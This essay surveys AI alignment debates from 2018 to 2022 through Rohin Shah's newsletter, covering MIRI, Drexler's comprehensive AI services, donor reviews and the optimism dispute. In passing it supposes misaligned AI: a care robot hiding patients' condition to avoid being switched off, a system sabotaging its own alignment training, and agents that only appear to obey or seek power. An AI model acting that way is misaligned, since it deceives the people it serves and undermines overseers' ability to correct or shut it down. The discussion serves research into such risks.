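Garrabrant ended the series by explaining that MIRI pursued these questions out of curiosity about confused concepts, without a clear path from each problem to a particular disaster. Shah supported this approach, but was less confident than MIRI seemed to be that intelligence has a clean mathematical description. He added that he would not want everyone at MIRI to move to applied work. Shah often skipped agent foundations because he found it hard to understand, so his doubts are better read as a statement of priorities than as a technical review.

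### What MIRI said later

In November 2019, Buck Shlegeris, who did research and outreach at MIRI, answered questions from readers of the EA Forum. Shah picked out six of his beliefs for issue #75 and disagreed with only one. This was the belief that ordinary machine learning would produce systems whose goals differ from those their developers trained for, that this would be hard to fix, and that the only solution was for developers to understand more clearly what they are doing when they build such systems. Shah strongly agreed that research on this kind of failure was extremely important, so he probably objected to the claim that it can't easily be fixed without deeper theory. Shah also cautioned that Shlegeris was answering a question about MIRI's motivation and might have been describing the organisation's beliefs rather than his own.

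When Shah covered embedded agency, MIRI was putting most of its effort into a different, more engineering-heavy set of alignment ideas, which it pursued from 2017 to 2020. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this work had "largely failed". According to MIRI (2024), the organisation began to scale back its alignment research around that time and turned towards governance and public awareness in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named broad public communication and policy change as the new top priority.

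The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in the time available. Demski, who lost his job, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

Shah had raised the same objection about time against Kosoy's agenda six years earlier. But MIRI judged that alignment research in the whole field had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that extinction was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. Its leaders did not conclude that Shah's preferred methods were better.

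Others have continued the theoretical work. The research group Dovetail, discussed in the post *Agent Foundations*, studies the mathematics of AI agents. Kosoy's agenda led to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may all be false. That possibility is the world-model problem that had confused Shah. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that researchers were still developing the theory in mid-2024.

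### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent. Shah highlighted the report in issue #40 in January 2019. Drexler's model is called Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is an AI system that does a limited job with limited resources and time. It can still be extremely capable. A superhuman translator would need detailed knowledge of history, science and engineering, but it would count as a service because it stops once it has translated a text.

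Drexler started from how people already make progress in AI. Researchers choose a problem, define a set of possible solutions, write down an objective and run an optimization method that finds a system to do the task. AI can gradually take over each of these steps. If one service discovers a better training method, developers can use it to improve many other services, including those that search for training methods, so the next discovery comes sooner. This acceleration doesn't require any service to rewrite its own code or have the goal of becoming more powerful. Drexler expected it to happen before anyone built a powerful agent capable of arbitrary general reasoning.

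If Drexler was right, Zhu's self-improving AI was the wrong starting point. Shah wrote that he "broadly" accepted the model and that it had been "informing my views for a long time". It may be the source of the intuition he could not explain in issue #13. He was still unsure how it should change research, since techniques such as recursive reward modeling would be useful for services too.

One objection to CAIS is that integrated agents will outperform separate services, so companies will build them. Shah discussed a related argument in two of his own posts, which he summarized in the same issue. He mostly agreed that goal-directed AI could exceed human performance and accepted that there were economic arguments for building it. But he replied that these arguments "do not have the force of a theorem" and that other designs might perform as well.

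MuZero, a DeepMind system covered in issue #75, illustrates the benefits of integration. DeepMind trained its model to predict only what matters for choosing good moves. Many earlier systems learned to predict their whole environment and then planned with that model, which wasted effort on details that didn't affect the plan. MuZero matched DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi with less computing power, and achieved the best results yet on Atari games. Nicholas Joseph, who wrote the summary, pointed out a drawback for safety, which is that the model's internal states are harder to audit because they need not mean anything to a person.

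A defender of CAIS can reply that MuZero is itself a service, since it plays a game and stops. Drexler's definition limits a system's task, resources and time, but not how much it knows or how closely its parts work together. The objection counts against CAIS only if removing those limits is worthwhile, for instance because an agent that stays with a project for months does not need a new briefing for every task. Drexler could even accept that agents will eventually outcompete services, since his claim was about which comes first.

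By 2026, general-purpose agents were doing a growing share of AI research, which partly fits Drexler's model. As he expected, AI improves AI through research and development. Agents write code and run experiments, and developers use the results to build the next model. No single system has suddenly become a superintelligence by rewriting itself. Developers also split large jobs among many agents, and each agent's assignment, with its own computing budget, looks much like a service.

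The systems that carry out the assignments look less like services. Drexler expected a large set of task-specific systems, but one general model can translate a text, write software and plan an experiment. He also expected automated AI research to come before capable general agents, but those agents arrived while people still directed much of the research. The line between improving technology and improving oneself has also become less clear, because a model can now help train its successor. That brings back the problem of robust delegation and could let a model with bad goals pass them on.

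The limits Drexler described on task, resources and time still exist, but developers now impose most of them from outside, through instructions, permissions and budgets. A translation service can only translate, whereas a general agent assigned to translate could do many other things, so its safety depends on whether it respects the limits or whether developers can enforce them.

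## 2019 to 2021: reviews of the field and disputes over priorities

The newsletter's paper-by-paper format was poorly suited to comparing agendas. Each December Shah pointed readers to a survey of the whole field by a writer called Larks, and in January 2020 he published one of his own. The newsletter also covered several arguments about which work deserved priority.

### Larks's advice to donors

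*2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* was the fifth edition in five years of a review by Larks, who had a background in institutional investment. Larks wrote for people deciding which AI safety organisation to give money to, and compared the work to GiveWell's evaluations of global health charities.

In the 2019 edition, Larks judged what each organisation had published in the past year and compared it with its budget. He also divided each organisation's cash and pledged funding by its planned spending for 2020, to see how urgently it needed money. MIRI had $9.35 million and planned to spend $6.8 million, enough for about 1.4 years. CHAI had enough for about 2.2 years. Larks was skeptical of charities that wanted to hold much more than 18 months of spending in reserve. He relied mainly on public information, which favors older organisations with a public record, and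 he thought donors without inside knowledge should accept that bias.

Larks gave extra credit for work that nobody else would do. Companies building self-driving cars will run into some safety problems and fix them for commercial reasons, but they have no reason to do MIRI's kind of theory. Even so, he stopped giving to MIRI that year, after many years of donations, because it had adopted a policy of keeping most results secret and outsiders could not tell whether it was withholding important results or producing none. He planned to give to CHAI, Ought, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and, in a change from earlier years, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants that individual donors could not easily find for themselves. He thought DeepMind and OpenAI did excellent work, but that small donors could not meaningfully support it.

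Larks published these choices in a letter-substitution cipher so that readers would reach their own conclusions first. In issue #78, in December 2019, Shah explained the purpose of the review but did not report the choices, one of which was the center where he worked. He recommended the review to anyone who wanted to donate, and called it "a stark demonstration of how much work doesn't get covered in this newsletter". Earlier that year, a reader had asked him for an annual list of the most important papers. Shah suggested picking papers from Larks's review and looking up their summaries in the newsletter's spreadsheet, which would also show the reader what someone besides Shah considered important. He added that the list might include work in agent foundations that he had never summarized.

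The two writers had a similar weakness, however, in that both told readers little about which work they thought was bad. Shah kept strong criticism out of the public newsletter, and Larks mostly ignored papers he thought were bad. Larks doubted this custom because he had several times met people he respected who admired work he found pointless, and had learned only by chance that others thought badly of work he admired. But he largely followed the custom because he disliked conflict.

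A year later, in *A new AI x-risk podcast and reviews of the field* (issue #130), Shah repeated his recommendation almost word for word for the 2020 edition. He also included a database of papers, mainly from 2016 to 2020, that Jess Riedel and a colleague had compiled. They tried to include only research motivated by the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the comments on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of them explained that some papers by Dan Hendrycks, who had written for the newsletter, were good but borderline, because somebody would probably have written them even if nobody worried about transformative AI. This criterion is close to Larks's test of what others would do anyway, and it can exclude useful research because that research is also useful for something else.

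### Shah's review of the arguments

In issue #78, Shah said that donors should read Larks, but that people who wanted their own understanding of the field needed something different, which he might write himself. Within weeks he wrote the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, selecting from about 500 articles and linking to more than 300. The full text was about 8,300 words long, and a short version went out as issue #84.

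Shah arranged the material by idea and left the names of authors and organisations out of the text, hoping readers would judge the arguments on their content rather than on their trust in whoever made them. He put his own opinions in italics, including the view that training an AI to keep deferring to people would provide much of the value of Christiano's agenda.

The section on value learning shows how this arrangement could connect agendas that a list of organisations would keep apart. If an AI learns what people want by watching them, it must know which of their actions were mistakes in order to do better than they do. But the same behavior fits many combinations of values and mistakes, so the data alone cannot separate the two. A commenter asked why it would be a catastrophe to treat every human action as an expression of human values. Shah replied that this would only produce an imitation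 of a human, and that the difficulty begins when developers want better than human performance, which competition will probably push them to seek. He added that a person may be better at recognizing a good outcome than at producing one, which is the assumption behind recursive reward modeling. In that case, an AI trained on people's evaluations could surpass them.

Leaving out names can also mislead readers, who cannot see when several passages draw on the same person and may count one opinion as several. The comparison of debate and amplification, for example, followed Christiano. The review also covered the field unevenly. Shah barely touched on interpretability, and he wrote only that there had been work on decision theory that he hadn't followed very much. He based a talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment*, on the review, but decided against a new edition in 2020, partly because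 he thought the old one still described the discussion well.

In April 2020 Shah and Buck Shlegeris discussed the review on a Future of Life Institute podcast, which Shah featured in issue #96. Shlegeris, then at MIRI, was the more pessimistic of the two. In issue #75, Shah had disagreed with him about whether ordinary machine learning produces systems with the wrong goals in a way that is hard to fix. That question matters to nearly every agenda in the review, because if developers can fix such failures as they appear, much less depends on choosing the right agenda in advance.

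### Would the problem be solved by default?

Shah had set out the optimistic answer three months earlier, in issue #80. That issue drew 95 comments, while no other numbered issue in his index has more than 20. In it, he summarized interviews that AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, had conducted with him, Christiano, Adam Gleave of CHAI and the economist Robin Hanson. All four expected progress to be fairly gradual and researchers to fix problems once there was clear evidence of them. AI Impacts had sought out people with doubts about AI risk, so their agreement is weak evidence of how common the view was.

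Christiano thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve that loss. Gleave saw about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's position would have it. Hanson thought a hundred or so people should work on AI risk for now, and that the rest of the effort should wait until there were concrete designs to study. Shah agreed with almost all of Hanson's case, although it implied that Shah himself should not be doing safety research.

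Shah gave a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without further work by people focused on the long-term future. If AI capabilities jumped suddenly, he put the chance of doom at 70%, with much more uncertainty. The two figures imply that he gave a sudden jump a probability of at most about 14% (0.10 ÷ 0.70), so his optimism depended heavily on a forecast about the speed of progress. His original figure, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, was narrower than the one in the newsletter. It was the chance that AI systems would not cause human extinction by working against people, and he had not yet adjusted it for other researchers' opinions.

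Commenters criticized Christiano's argument that few things can reduce the value of the future by 10%, because a hundred of them would leave almost nothing (0.9^100 is about 1 in 38,000). Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, asked why anyone should assume that the future is not that bleak. One commenter defended the argument by saying that if some possible worlds are fragile and others robust, nearly all the expected value lies in the robust ones, so people should act as if they live in a robust one. Another compared this to falling from a 90-story building. Most of the expected value lies in the unlikely case that there is a net below, but this does not make the net any more likely. Richard Ngo found Christiano's original wording misleading. He accepted the argument as a guide to decisions, but it cannot support a claim that AI risk will probably be solved.

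The main dispute was about warning signs. The commenter FactorialCode argued that machine learning researchers tend to patch problems without solving them. His examples included the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. Uber had programmed it to delay evasive action after detecting an imminent collision. Shah accepted that this counted against his position. FactorialCode also thought that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would change the field's habits, and that an AI able to cause one would be only slightly weaker than an AI able to kill everyone.

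Shah suggested a smaller warning, in which a care robot hides its patients' condition to avoid being switched off, until one of them dies. After FactorialCode pointed to a health care algorithm that had already made bad decisions for many patients, Shah revised his answer. He now expected researchers to react only if they believed that general AI was near and saw a system cause harm while "knowing" that people did not want it. This stricter condition makes a useful warning less likely to come early.

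John Wentworth, an independent researcher, asked whether Shah's view depended mainly on people being able to try things and correct them if there is no sudden jump. Shah mostly agreed, adding that powerful systems might not pursue goals at all and that early evidence would help people coordinate. Wentworth accepted the argument for iteration in a gradual world, but not Shah's other two points. He thought that if one system did suddenly become extremely capable, a lack of goals would not make it safe, and millions of people might be able to build another.

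A commenter called Ofer suggested that a jump could happen if a company spent $1 billion on an automated search for better neural network designs and found general AI by luck. Shah answered that an earlier $100 million search would have found something almost as good. If the quality of designs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n random designs scores n/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.990 for 100 designs and 0.999 for 1,000. But this example caps quality at 1, and the smaller search almost reaches that cap. Shah admitted that real distributions probably have far more bad designs than good ones, and Ofer replied that the $1 billion search might cover designs quite unlike any that earlier searches had tried.

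### Work that companies will not do

Wei Dai concluded from Shah's optimism that if companies will respond to warnings and make sure their AI does not deceive people or work against them, people worried about the long term should work on other problems. Shah agreed. The problems Wei Dai had in mind were philosophical mistakes and harms that reduce the value of the future without killing anyone soon, and he objected to using "AI risk" to mean only accidents with disobedient systems. Shah also wrote that conversations with governance researchers in the past week had made him less optimistic about races between developers. In the interview he had argued that racing was not worth the risk for anyone, because it gains a little power but slightly raises the risk of extinction.

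Andrew Critch of CHAI turned a similar argument into a research agenda. He and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* in 2020, and Shah covered it in issue #103. They asked how people can avoid extinction whether or not anyone works out what makes an AI beneficial. They sorted research by the number of people and AI systems involved. Most alignment research concerned one person and one AI. Critch expected companies to make progress on that case because they cannot sell a product that ignores its user. He was more worried about many institutions running many AI systems, because the overall result could be fatal even if each system served its owner well. An interview with Critch on this subject was the highlight of issue #118.

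In a later post, the highlight of issue #128, Critch scored research areas out of ten for how much they help to prevent extinction. Learning human preferences and making systems robust in unfamiliar situations each got 1, agent foundations got 3, and interpretability and accountability each got 8. He wanted researchers to anticipate what the public and governments will demand of AI and show that those demands can technically be met, because lawmakers can more easily require something when nobody can say it is impossible.

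Shah's priorities were nearly the reverse. In issue #80 he had said his main concern was the problem of creating an AI that tries to do what its user wants. The two men agreed that companies have a motive to solve this problem but differed on whether that motive is enough. Shah's own condition for a useful warning suggests a reason to doubt that it is, since a system that only appears to obey sells as well as one that does obey.

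Another difficulty with Critch's approach is that it is often unclear whether a governance goal would help at all. Stricter safety rules in the United States and Europe, for example, might move AI development to countries with lower standards. Shah reported this problem in issue #130, in his summary of a post by Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy. Because of it, Muehlhauser mostly funded research and training, along with measures that seemed unlikely to do harm.

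The same issue included one of Critch's technical results. Several people with different beliefs want to share one AI. They could agree on a policy that maximizes a weighted sum of how well each expects to do:

w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂]

Here u is what a person values, w is that person's weight, and E is the expectation under that person's own beliefs. As evidence comes in, the AI in effect multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had given to the evidence. Suppose two farmers with equal weights share an irrigation system. One gives drought an 80% chance and the other 20%. If drought comes, the first farmer's interests count four times as much as the second's from then on. Both accept the deal in advance because each expects to be right, but the one who is wrong ends up worse off. Shah wrote that he had not previously understood all of Critch's reasons for this work. Critch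 saw the unfairness as a problem and hoped for more research on how people who disagree can share control of an AI.

### From methods to complete plans

Other disputes were about whether the existing methods amounted to a plan. In issue #78 Shah summarized a dilemma from Daniel Kokotajlo for anyone who hopes to align AI built with current techniques. If developers train a system from the start by a method such as debate, it will probably lose to systems trained by whatever works best. If they first train the most capable system they can and align it afterwards, it may already have bad goals and sabotage the second stage. Shah favored a third option, raised in the comments, of training and aligning the system at the same time. A second system that learns to answer questions about what the main model already knows might add only a fraction to the resources needed, or it might add a great deal,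 and he did not think anyone could tell yet.

Evan Hubinger of MIRI turned these worries into a checklist in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, which Shah featured in issue #102 in June 2020. Hubinger asked four questions of each proposal:

- Is the training objective one that people would be happy to see a system pursue?
- Will training produce a system that actually pursues it?
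- Can developers afford to train a system this way when others do not?
- Will the result perform as well as its rivals?

Most of the eleven proposals combined amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling with a way of checking the trained system, such as tools for inspecting its internal workings. Two were quite different. In one, people would study what a model had learned but never let it act. The other would train an AI in science and engineering while keeping it ignorant of people, so that it would be bad at deceiving them. The checklist showed that the three agendas of 2018 mainly addressed the first question.

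Hubinger and others had described the second danger as a trained system that contains its own search process with its own explicit objective. Shah thought most powerful systems were very unlikely to fit this definition. In issue #78, he supported a proposal to study any system that keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong thing. He hoped researchers would not specialize in a design that might never exist.

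Shah also argued with Daniel Filan, another researcher at CHAI, about what aligned systems should be built to do. Filan wanted developers to give AI well-defined tasks, such as building a thriving city, because they could tell whether they were succeeding and could raise the difficulty gradually. Shah preferred systems that try to be helpful and ask people what they want. In issue #130 he conceded that he had not addressed Filan's best points. He now agreed that each system should have a specific job, and kept only the hope that one training method could make all of them helpful.

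### Practice on large models

By March 2021 researchers had GPT-3, a language model that seemed to contain more knowledge about many subjects than most of its users had. In the post that Shah featured in issue #141, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy argued that researchers should practice on such models. GPT-3's training text included a great deal about medicine, but the model was trained to continue a text rather than to give the best advice it could. Cotra proposed that people without medical training try to get good advice out of the model, and that experts check the result at the end. This imitates a future in which nobody is expert enough to check, but still lets researchers find out whether a method worked.

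The proposal gave alignment research the feedback it had lacked in 2018. It did not resolve Gauthier's doubt about whether such lessons carry over to later systems, or MIRI's worry about methods that only appear to work.

Shah later led the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, and his interview with Wiblin supports part of Cotra's case. He said that a model such as Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and that a change meant to improve safety has "random downstream knock-on effects" on the others. Researchers are unlikely to discover this kind of obstacle without working on a real model.

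### Optimists and pessimists

In issue #171, in January 2022, Shah returned to the question of issue #80, this time summarizing a long debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, a committed pessimist. Yudkowsky argued that an AI powerful enough to change the world's course must produce plans that work despite obstacles, which requires it to reason about consequences and search for ways around those obstacles. Developers select for that ability when they select for impressive results, but this does not determine which goals the plans serve. Most goals are easier to reach with more power and without human interference, so he thought catastrophe was the likely outcome.

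Ngo suggested that such abilities could be used more safely if an AI helped with alignment research without acting in the world, or described a plan and left people to carry it out. Yudkowsky replied that an AI good enough to make a real difference to alignment research would already be dangerous, and that people can destroy themselves by following a plan they do not understand.

Shah accepted much of Yudkowsky's account of why planning is dangerous, but he remained more optimistic for three reasons. First, measures like Ngo's raise the level of intelligence at which a system becomes lethal, which may provide enough safety for as long as it is needed. Second, training might produce acceptable goals without much special effort. Third, he expected some coordination against the riskiest projects. He thought the debate should have spent longer on whether a safe AI can do useful alignment research.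 He still held his underlying forecast from 2019 that simple rules of thumb in AI systems would gradually become more sophisticated, whereas Yudkowsky expected a sharper change in kind.

### Later comparisons

Larks published another review in December 2021, and the newsletter ended the following July. In 2023 Gavin Leech and a co-author began a new series with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*. For each agenda they gave a short description, the reason its supporters thought it would help, who was working on it and roughly how many they were, recent results, and published criticism. They called the review shallow because they were not specialists in most of the areas and had spent only about an hour on each entry. It combines Larks's attention to who does the work with Shah's interest in the arguments, and it links to criticism, which both had mostly withheld.
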